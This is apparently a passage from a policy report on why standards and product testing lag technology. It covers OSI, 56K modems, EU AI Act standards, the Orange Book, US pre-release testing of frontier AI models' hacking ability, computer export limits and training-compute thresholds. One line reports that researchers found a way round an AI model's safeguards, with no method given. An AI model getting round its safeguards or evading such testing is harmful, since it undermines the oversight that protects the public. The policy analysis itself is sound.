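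TCP/IP, meanwhile, was already running. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn had published the basic design in 1974, and the US Defense Department's research network switched to it on 1 January 1983. Universities soon got it with the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Many officials and engineers still regarded TCP/IP as a stopgap until OSI was ready.

The US government tried to use its purchasing power to speed up the adoption of OSI. In August 1988 the agency now called NIST published the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP, which picked a workable set from OSI's many options. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for GOSIP when they bought new networking products of the kinds it covered. But agencies could obtain waivers, and the rule didn't require them to use the OSI products they bought. Many met the standard only on paper, buying equipment that supported OSI but still using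 TCP/IP, which worked and connected them to the people they wanted to reach. By the early 1990s, as Simcoe recounts, TCP/IP had become the de facto standard for computer networking. NIST withdrew the requirement in May 1995, when a revised profile let agencies choose TCP/IP instead.

The IETF is a committee too, so this was not simply a victory of the market over committees. When the board that oversaw it proposed in 1992 to build the next internet protocol on an OSI design, the members objected so strongly that the board backed down. Timing seems to have mattered more than whether a committee was involved. TCP/IP's designers wrote the basic protocols before there was much money in them, when ω was small, and Simcoe suggests that this contributed to the internet's later success. The IETF also put working software first. It promoted a protocol from its first grade of standard to the next only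 if several groups had built it independently (Simcoe and Watson 2019, *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*). OSI's committees often agreed on the text first and left others to find out whether it worked.

The format of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity came out of the OSI effort. It survived because it was useful without the other OSI standards.

### The 56K modem

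Modem makers faced a similar deadlock in 1997 and resolved it in about a year. At the time, home users in the United States connected to the internet over the telephone line at no more than 33 kilobits per second. Rockwell supplied the technology for over 80% of the market through resellers, the largest of which was US Robotics. When faster modems became possible, US Robotics developed its own 56K design, X2. Rockwell joined Motorola and Lucent in backing a rival design, K56Flex.

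Both designs reached the market early in 1997, and within six months they were about equal in price and quality. Customers got the higher speed only if their internet provider had equipment of the same design. Otherwise, their connection dropped back to 33K. By October just over half of providers had upgraded, but neither design led, and the largest providers, including AOL and AT&T, had bought neither. Some small providers gained from the confusion because it let them set themselves apart from their neighbours. Simcoe and Watson cite research which found that those competing in the same local market tended to split evenly between the designs.

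The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had expected to take two years to agree on a common standard. Slow sales put pressure on everyone to move faster. In February 1998 the ITU announced consensus on a compromise, V.90, which it had produced faster than any previous standard. It formally approved V.90 in September, and modems sold well afterwards. People who had bought a modem of either older design could update its built-in software to work with V.90.

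US Robotics agreed to this even though X2 seemed to be ahead. According to the economists Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman, cited by Simcoe and Watson, the firm had probably never expected to win outright, but its early lead persuaded Rockwell and the others to put much of US Robotics' patented technology into V.90. US Robotics would no longer have to sell modems under licence from Rockwell. In Simcoe's model, this concession has a high γ because it was worth a lot to the firm that received it, US Robotics.

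The modem makers had patents to trade, and the deadlock was costing them sales. A committee on AI safety often lacks both advantages. Customers keep buying AI systems without a safety standard, so a developer loses little from a month's delay. In the war of attrition, talks can drag on indefinitely under those conditions.

### Drafting the European AI standards

The standards for the EU's AI Act are the largest current test of whether a committee can keep up with the technology. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

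The work falls to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has hundreds of experts from 35 countries. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen, and describes heated disputes over its working methods and rules of participation. Elsewhere, Smith lists other causes of delay, including the complexity of the subject and the standards bodies' limited resources. The Commission also wanted standards in areas where no state of the art existed, which slows a committee because it has no established practice to write down.

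So some of the delay looks like the useful kind in Simcoe's model, in which members wait because the best available text is not yet good enough. Standard-setting outside AI can also be slow. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard went on for more than a decade.

In autumn 2025 the boards above JTC 21 stepped in to speed up its work. On 30 September they postponed new projects that the Commission had not requested until the committee had dealt with public comments on its existing ones. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The boards also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if the earlier public enquiry, in which national members comment and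 vote, had gone well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The leaders of several of the projects objected within days. In a letter reported in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that giving drafts to a few chosen experts broke the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) identifies the drafts as those on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was proving hardest. These are also among the parts of the Act where mistakes could most harm the people the Act is supposed to protect.

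CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* replied that the drafting experts would come from those already active in the committee, that the working groups would see each text before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. This defence has a weak point in how the committee will treat comments. If a draft skips the final vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so someone who finds a serious mistake may see it published anyway and have to wait for the second edition.

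It is not clear that the emergency measures saved much time. EN 18286 on quality management, the only AI Act standard so far finished and cited in the EU's Official Journal, was not in serious trouble. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. It also does not seem to have skipped the final vote, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The standard took 38 months from the Commission's request to publication. About 29 of those passed before the working group had an agreed draft, and skipping the final vote can save only part of the remaining nine.

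The small drafting groups address the longer stretch, but in Simcoe's model the effect of committee size on delay is ambiguous, because each member of a small group has a better chance of winning and so more reason to hold out. A smaller group should help if the delay comes from too many people editing one text, but it is less likely to help if the members want different things.

The risk management standard shows how long the rest may take. Work on it began in April 2024. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. In late October the European Parliament still listed every harmonised standard except EN 18286 as under development. The missing standards were one reason the EU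 postponed the duties on high-risk AI, so a company that wanted more time could benefit from a slow committee. None of these accounts shows that any member stalled on purpose.

Outsiders would find this hard to check, because they cannot yet calculate a suit-to-beard ratio for the European AI standards. Simcoe could measure commercial influence at the IETF because its mailing lists are public. A complaint to the European Ombudsman alleged that large technology companies dominate JTC 21, and objected that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to disclose who the members are or whose interests they represent. According to the complaint, minutes of the meetings are not public either. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards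 for AI*, 2026).

### What faster drafting gives up

A neutral tie-breaker is one way to end a deadlock. Farrell and Simcoe studied this idea in a separate model, in which each firm knows how good its own design is but not how good its rival's is. Long talks have some use in this model, because the firm with the better design tends to hold out longer. Even so, Farrell and Simcoe found that a neutral party with no knowledge of the designs can improve matters by breaking the deadlock, although it will sometimes pick the worse design. The IETF has a mild version of this, in which a committee's chair decides when there is "rough consensus", which needs well over half of the active participants but not all of them.

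In Europe the Commission could play this part through "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready. Its October proposal would clarify their use. Members who hold out would risk getting a text that none of them wrote. That might push them to agree, but the Commission depends on standards bodies partly because they have expertise it lacks. It also has a stake in the timetable of its own law.

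Committees can also publish the parts they agree on and leave out the rest, as JTC 21 seems to be doing. In November 2025 its standard on trustworthiness had two parts, one of which covered logging, transparency and human oversight. A later list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, gives each of those three subjects its own part. An argument over human oversight therefore no longer has to hold up the rules on logging.

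Leaving out the disputed content is riskier. The draft on risk management requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to the *AI Risk Management* project page at DIN, the German standards institute. There are decent reasons for this, since the standard has to cover systems as different as hiring software and power-grid controls, and a numerical limit might go out of date sooner than anything else in the text. But the limit would also force a company to hold back a product that didn't meet it. Without one, a provider can write criteria that its system already meets, so the standard could be easy to agree on and stay current for years without changing any decisions.

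NIST aims to save time at the start by giving standards bodies "zero drafts" as proposals. This is a sensible stage to shorten, since the long stage for EN 18286 was reaching an agreed draft. A government agency also has no product to favour, and developers can start using a public draft while the committee is still working. But a zero draft lacks the endorsement that lets firms know what others intend to do, and the standards body can reopen any part of it.

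Early use can make the later argument worse. Simcoe and Watson describe how chip makers sold "pre-standard" products while a committee was still writing the Wi-Fi standard, and pushed the committee towards the technology they were already selling. A developer that has built its testing around NIST's draft would have a similar reason to resist changes, even good ones. NIST could reduce the problem by handing over its drafts quickly, before many firms have invested in them, but that would leave less time to learn whether the drafts work.

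None of this would help yet with European standards for the most capable models. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose AI models as of October 2026. If it asked in January 2027 and the first standard took as long as EN 18286, that standard would appear in March 2030.

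## When testing a product takes longer than replacing it

After a committee agrees on a standard, someone still has to test products against it. If the test takes long enough, the maker will have replaced the product before the result comes out, and buyers must choose between a rated old version and an unrated new one. The US government ran into this problem in the 1980s, when it began rating the security of commercial computer systems. The agency that housed that programme now plays a leading role in testing frontier models.

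### How long a rating stays current

Suppose a maker releases a new version every R months, and testers publish their rating of each version E months after its release. The newest version then has a rating for this share of its time as the newest:

**(R − E) / R**

If E is larger than R, the newest version never has a rating.

Suppose a laboratory needs nine months to test an operating system. If the maker releases a version every three years, each one has a rating for 27 of its 36 months as the latest version, or 75% of the time. With yearly releases, the share falls to 25%. If versions come every six months, the first version's rating arrives three months after the second has gone on sale, and a customer who insists on a rated product is always one or two versions behind. The laboratory may also need more staff at that pace, since a team that tests one version at a time can finish only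 two out of every three.

Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in August 1996. It received its US government security rating in late 1999, a few months before Windows 2000 replaced it, so it had the rating for less than a tenth of its time as the newest version.

Testers can start before release, but the maker may still be changing the product. If so, the maker has to either delay the launch until testing ends or sell a version that differs from the one tested. Testers can also examine less of the product or carry a rating over from one version to the next. Carrying a rating over is reasonable after a small repair but not after a redesign. The American programme had a procedure for carrying ratings over, and its successor eventually chose to test less.

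### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s, the US military wanted to keep classified and unclassified information on the same computers. The Air Force's transport command, for example, ran mostly unclassified flights but occasionally had to hide a mission from users of the same computer who lacked security clearance. A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware concluded that the technology of the time could not do this safely.

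*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, by Lipner, describes what the government tried next. Lipner worked on the problem in the 1970s, reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later led security work at Microsoft, so the account reflects inside knowledge and, in part, a vendor's perspective. For much of the 1970s, the military paid contractors and universities to develop secure systems. The most ambitious of these projects lost its funding in 1976. Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, then changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, commercial makers would build their ordinary products to meet them, and government evaluators would rate the results.

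In 1981 the Department of Defense set up a centre for this work, later called the National Computer Security Center (NCSC). It belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. In August 1983 the centre published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, soon known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

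The criteria distinguish discretionary access control, in which a file's owner decides who may read it, from mandatory access control, in which the system labels every file and user and enforces the labels whatever the owner wants. Under mandatory control, a program running for an officer with a Top Secret clearance cannot copy Top Secret text into a file that an uncleared colleague can open. The table lists the classes from least to most secure, with examples that officials had in mind in 1982.

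| Class | Main requirement | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | Products without an evaluation |
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | Most mature commercial systems, such as Unix |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does and clears old data from reused storage | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes, such as RACF |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | A Honeywell system modified for the military |
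| B2 | Mandatory control throughout a carefully structured design | Multics, as modified for the Air Force |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse thoroughly | An abandoned version of Multics |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | Honeywell's SCOMP |

The NCSC expected vendors to start at C2, add mandatory control to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military most needed. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". They assumed that commercial customers would want mandatory control too, so the market would pay for much of the work.

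### How the evaluators' interpretations grew

IBM got the first surprise in 1984, when the NCSC rated its RACF product C1 after a draft of the criteria had named it as a likely C2. Discussion at the time centred on object reuse, the requirement that a new file contain no data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, included it and earned a C2 rating at about the same time. Lipner thinks IBM should have seen the problem coming, because the requirement was in the text.

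Later disputes were harder to foresee. C2 requires control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. The drafters had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but other people applied the text. Vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether a channel for passing messages between running programs was a named object. They also disagreed about how far the login and audit rules applied to operators in the machine room, who could reach the hardware anyway. Examples of real systems in each class might have settled some of these questions, but the NCSC had removed them before publication.

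The two sides argued on an online forum that the NCSC set up in 1985, which collected more than 2,500 entries in 15 years. According to a 1988 entry, "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant to system security, a definition that a vendor could hardly plan for.

Demands for paperwork also grew. The Orange Book required only limited design documentation for C2 and B1. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were insisting on much more, saying they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired people to write documents for the evaluators that the vendors' own developers did not use. Evaluators also required one vendor to isolate the security software on a computer that did only administrative work and ran no untrusted programs.

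Some of these demands may have been sensible. Evaluators are blamed for flaws in the products they rate but don't pay for extra checks, so asking for more is safer for them. But new interpretations tended to increase E, and vendors could not schedule for interpretations that did not exist when work on the product began.

### Evaluations from 1984 to 1998

The NCSC published its first three evaluations in 1984 and did not complete more than four in a year until 1992.

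| Year | Completed | Year | Completed | Year | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 3 | 1989 | 3 | 1994 | 17 |
| 1985 | 2 | 1990 | 4 | 1995 | 11 |
| 1986 | 3 | 1991 | 4 | 1996 | 4 |
| 1987 | 2 | 1992 | 6 | 1997 | 6 |
| 1988 | 3 | 1993 | 5 | 1998 | 3 |

The total of 76 in 15 years makes the programme look more productive than it was, because it includes repeat evaluations of new versions as well as a few databases and network products.

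The shortage was worst in the high classes. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, were rated B2 or above. That year Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, cancelled the evaluation of its high-security system because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a type of Unix for personal computers, but stopped selling it and gave it to a security consulting firm.

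The government therefore lowered its aim. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the NCSC promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the policy probably worked, although the large increase came in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through the C2 evaluation, so an agency could comply by buying what it would have bought anyway. This gave the policy an advantage over the government's OSI purchasing rule, which made agencies ask for products that many of them never used.

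### Why the higher classes failed

Slow and costly testing was part of the problem. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) called the NCSC's process "very time consuming" and said it delayed products because vendors had to finish building a system before its final evaluation could start. But slow testing does not explain why C2 did so much better than the higher classes. C2 products went through the same organisation and the same arguments over interpretation, yet their number grew once agencies had to buy them. The comparison is imperfect because the higher classes required more evidence and probably took longer to evaluate.

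Unwanted features explain more. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory control and would not use it. Even the military struggled with it. The Naval Research Laboratory found in an experiment with military messages that a system built on the standard mathematical model of mandatory control was almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but doing so undermined the guarantee the model was supposed to give.

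The Orange Book made this worse by combining a product's security features and its assurance into a single scale. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the features work. The National Research Council distinguished between the two, using the example of two picnic tables that look identical, although only one is made of treated wood. Under the single scale, a bank that wanted the more careful construction of a B2 system had to take the labels as well, even if it had no use for them.

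Bundling gave vendors a few clear targets and let evaluators gain experience by seeing many products of the same class. It also stopped inexperienced buyers from asking for combinations that made little sense, such as elaborate access controls with no audit records. But if a class combined high assurance with the wrong feature, buyers who did not want the feature lost the assurance too.

The government was also too small a customer to change what vendors built. A panel of experts, which estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure systems cost $100 million a year, had assumed that once the research was done, the government could write specifications and suppliers would build to them, as defence contractors did. Commercial computer makers instead treated the government as one customer among many. This would have mattered less if businesses had wanted the same features, as they did at C2. Unwanted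 features therefore seem to have been the main cause of the failure, with the small government market almost as important. Slow testing added to the problem, but a vendor can accept a long evaluation if enough customers will buy the product afterwards.

### The floor it raised and the Common Criteria

The case for the Orange Book rests on its lower classes. Most major vendors took their operating systems through C2 evaluation, and the controls that C2 required are common today. Ratings could also help customers compare products. IBM had left a protection out of RACF because of its effect on performance, and customers could see from the ratings that a rival product, ACF2, included it. But Lipner calls it an open question whether vendors would have added the same features without the programme. Lipner's overall verdict is negative because so much research and engineering went into controls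 that customers never used and documentation that existed only for evaluators.

The NCSC accepted only American vendors. European countries created their own criteria, and vendors that sold in both markets needed two evaluations. Governments eventually replaced both sets of criteria with the Common Criteria, an international scheme that Lipner dates to an agreement in 1999. When Lipner wrote, 17 countries ran evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

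A shared scheme removed the duplicate tests, but at first it kept the long design documents and frequent interpretations. Windows 2000 received its Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, a year after Windows XP had replaced it on the desktop. In the formula, E was about 32 months and R was about 20, so the desktop version was never certified while it was the newest.

Faster evaluations might not have helped much. In the late 1990s, a growing industry of researchers began looking for security flaws in commercial products and found that rated products resisted attack no better than unrated ones. By 2005, some national schemes were questioning the whole evaluation process. In early 2014, the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the central task of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. It decided to limit evaluations to narrow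 tests of specific features. These tests are quicker and easier to repeat, but they leave most of the system unexamined.

### Design review and field evaluation

In 1991, the National Research Council had suggested a different way to save time. An independent team would review a product's design while it was still cheap to change. The product would then go on sale after fairly light testing, and evaluators would study installed systems with the help of an organised system for reporting and tracking incidents. Bug fixes would fall under this continuing field evaluation, and only a release that changed what the system did would need another design review.

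This would shorten the delay before release without giving up outside scrutiny. It would also give testers evidence from real attacks, which the NCSC's process largely lacked. The Council admitted that early customers would not get the full benefit of evaluation, and expected the most cautious to wait before buying. It also hoped that customers would eventually demand systems that met a baseline, which would give vendors a reason to support stricter tests.

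The proposal suits products whose early faults do limited damage and are easy to repair. It suits some dangers of frontier models less well. A developer can fix a flaw in a chatbot after the first complaints, but if a new model helps someone disable a hospital's network, a later fix won't undo the harm to that hospital. A design review would also miss part of the problem, because developers cannot reliably tell from a model's design how good it will be at hacking. They have to train the model and test it, so some testing before release is hard to avoid for capabilities like this.

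### Testing frontier models under Executive Order 14409

The US government moved towards such testing after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whose early access is meant to make critical infrastructure more secure. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

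A May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme requires less than the Orange Book did. A developer does not have to redesign its model or write a description of how it works, and evaluators can learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability by giving it hacking tasks. This should make E much smaller. But the benchmark measures only hacking ability, not how well the model's safeguards hold. The published order also does not set a level of safety that a covered model must meet, so the scheme could work as written without stopping an unsafe release.

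The NSA has a double role, as its centre did in the 1980s. The agency's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models are above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider to catch mistakes. Vendors in the 1980s could read the Orange Book and argue with evaluators about its meaning, but AI developers may not even learn how their models did, since the order tells agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a developer can decline to provide access but cannot see or contest the benchmark used to label its model (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

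Secrecy keeps developers from training on a hacking test's tasks and foreign governments from learning what the NSA considers difficult. But it also prevents outsiders from noticing if the agency's interpretation of the threshold changes from one model to the next, as interpretations of C2 did.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. They would provide a second opinion, and agencies would still make the final decision. But staff from such centres also served on the Orange Book's evaluation teams, and requirements grew despite their independence from vendors. Published rules on how the threshold may change would address that problem more directly, and the NSA could write them without revealing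 the tasks.

### Who takes part and what evaluators have tested

The White House planned to share details of the August testing framework only with participating companies, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the text was still secret in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

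There is no public list of participants. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the framework with officials on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also mentions Google and Meta in connection with that day's briefing. Attending a briefing does not mean a company agreed to the tests. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say which developers had provided it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

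The programme leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that performs badly in use, so the case for testing before release is strongest for these models.

Government testing of AI began before the order. By May 2026 NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Reports soon followed that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and the Office of Senator Budd asked the White House about these reports in its *CAISI Letter* (2026). If the reports were right, the number of tests is a poor measure of what buyers can learn from them. A hospital choosing between two models, for example, could not use unpublished results, though those results could still influence a model's release.

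The clearest public case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that NIST's centre was reviewing the models in late June when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. This is unusually good evidence of a changed decision, but the decision changed because officials directly requested it, more than a month before the testing framework was complete.

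OpenAI also had a recent reason to agree. On 12 June the government had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The controls took both models off the market. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick later said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The sequence of events supports part of its argument. In the adoption rule, avoiding such controls works like a large reward s, which can make a costly delay worth accepting.

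The NSA may be going further in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not identify the models or any source for this claim. If the claim is true, the tests have more force than the order gives them, and developers face something close to a pass mark that they cannot see.

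A developer that cooperates with one government may not cooperate with another. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

### Thirty days and the pace of releases

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-5.6, reached its first users on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview, and the interval would have been shorter if OpenAI had not slowed the release to add safety testing. If testing began on the day of release, with R at 69 days, the length of the review would greatly affect how long a model had a result while it was still the newest.

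| Length of review | Share of the 69 days with a result |
|---|---|
| 14 days (wanted by some in industry) | 80% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 57% |
| 90 days (May draft) | none |

The order avoids this loss by placing the review before release. A model can then be released with its test complete, but up to 30 days late, which is 43% of the interval between the two OpenAI models. In the adoption rule, d would be about one month, twice the delay in the example where neither developer would adopt the test alone.

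The actual delay could be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and developers can do their own testing at the same time. During the GPT-5.6 preview, for example, OpenAI planned two more weeks of human attempts to break its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The delay could also be longer, because the 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait beyond that.

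The interval may also be getting shorter. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that by 29 September, 26 days after Astra's debut, OpenAI had pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 because of security worries. If a developer finished a new model every 26 days and each needed a 30-day review, evaluators would have to start reviewing one model before they had finished the last.

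Even at OpenAI's slower pace of one model every 69 days, four developers would produce about 21 models a year for review. The NCSC never completed more than 17 evaluations in a year. The NSA can probably keep up if its benchmark is mostly automated. But a small change to an existing model can matter as much as a release under a new name, and the public cannot tell whether updated versions of reviewed models must be retested.

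## How thresholds and tests go out of date

The drafters of a testing rule have to specify which products it covers and which results matter, and they often do this with a number. The number is a proxy for a danger that is harder to measure. For example, a limit on a computer's speed can be a proxy for the risk that a foreign army will use the computer to design weapons. The rule stays the same while products improve, so a number that was about right at the start may soon cover harmless products or miss dangerous ones.

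### US export limits on fast computers

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export fast computers because foreign militaries could use them to simulate nuclear explosions, design weapons and manage battles. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1992 the limit was 195 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress).

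The government raised the limit repeatedly in between. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the table's figures from that year on are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Limit | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Faster machines and new uses for them |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The worldwide spread of fast computers |
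| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Faster microprocessors |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Faster microprocessors |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Faster microprocessors |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Further advances across the industry |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Servers with 32 Itanium processors |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Clusters of ordinary computers, and flaws in the measure |
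| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | |

The limit of 7,000 lasted more than three years, but the next four limits together lasted only 31 months. The official reasons for raising the limit were similar each time. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) cited continuing advances in the computer industry. Three months later, the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), which put the sixth revision into effect, cited rapid advances in computing capability. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000, the same figure the government chose as the new limit.

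Congress made the thresholds slower to change. Under a law for fiscal year 1998, exporters had to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries in this group. The President could raise that threshold, but the change took effect only six months after he justified it in writing. In 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review its computer policy every six months, so a new threshold could be due for review on the day it took effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

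Buyers could also get around a limit on each machine by linking several slower ones that each fell below it. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that users in China were clustering lower-end computers in this way.

### Replacing the measure

MTOPS also became a worse measure of the computers that mattered. A 1995 study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls, citing the lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the law required it. The government replaced the measure only in April 2006, more than ten years after the study.

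The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the formula went wrong by counting short, simple operations, which cheap chips had come to perform very quickly for video and sound. This overstated the power of ordinary computers for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also failed to distinguish them from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for some military work.

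The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it doesn't. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops (trillions of operations per second), while other machines needed one only above 2.5. Officials had considered other measures since 1999, including a count of processors. The bureau said they all raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

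Even with a better formula, the bureau still had to choose a limit. It chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters of ordinary computers among the fastest in the world. The limit therefore reflected both what was dangerous and what the United States could still keep from other countries. These are different criteria. Engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and a computer that can help design a warhead is just as dangerous after it becomes widely available.

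These revisions look suspicious by the test of timing and direction, because every one of them loosened the rule and computer makers had lobbied for higher limits. Many were probably still made in good faith, since requiring a licence for something buyers can get elsewhere doesn't protect anyone. But members of Congress complained that the administration had not clearly assessed how the increases would affect national security. Without that assessment, it is hard to tell which increases gave up controls that still worked.

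### Training compute as a measure of danger

AI laws use a similar number, training compute, which is the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one above 10^26. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

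Progress makes these thresholds wrong in two opposite ways. First, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed the thresholds each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post carried by *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

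Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. A common estimate, which comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need:

- about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year
- about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of six every year, a model that sits at California's threshold today could be matched with compute below that threshold almost at once, and below the EU's after about 15 months. A threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering that capability. Raising it, as the US did with computers, would exempt more models, including dangerous ones as well as harmless ones.

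The sixfold figure is an average and may not hold for every developer. Davidson points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times at 10^20. A small developer might therefore need more compute to match last year's frontier model than dividing by six suggests, though the amount needed would still fall.

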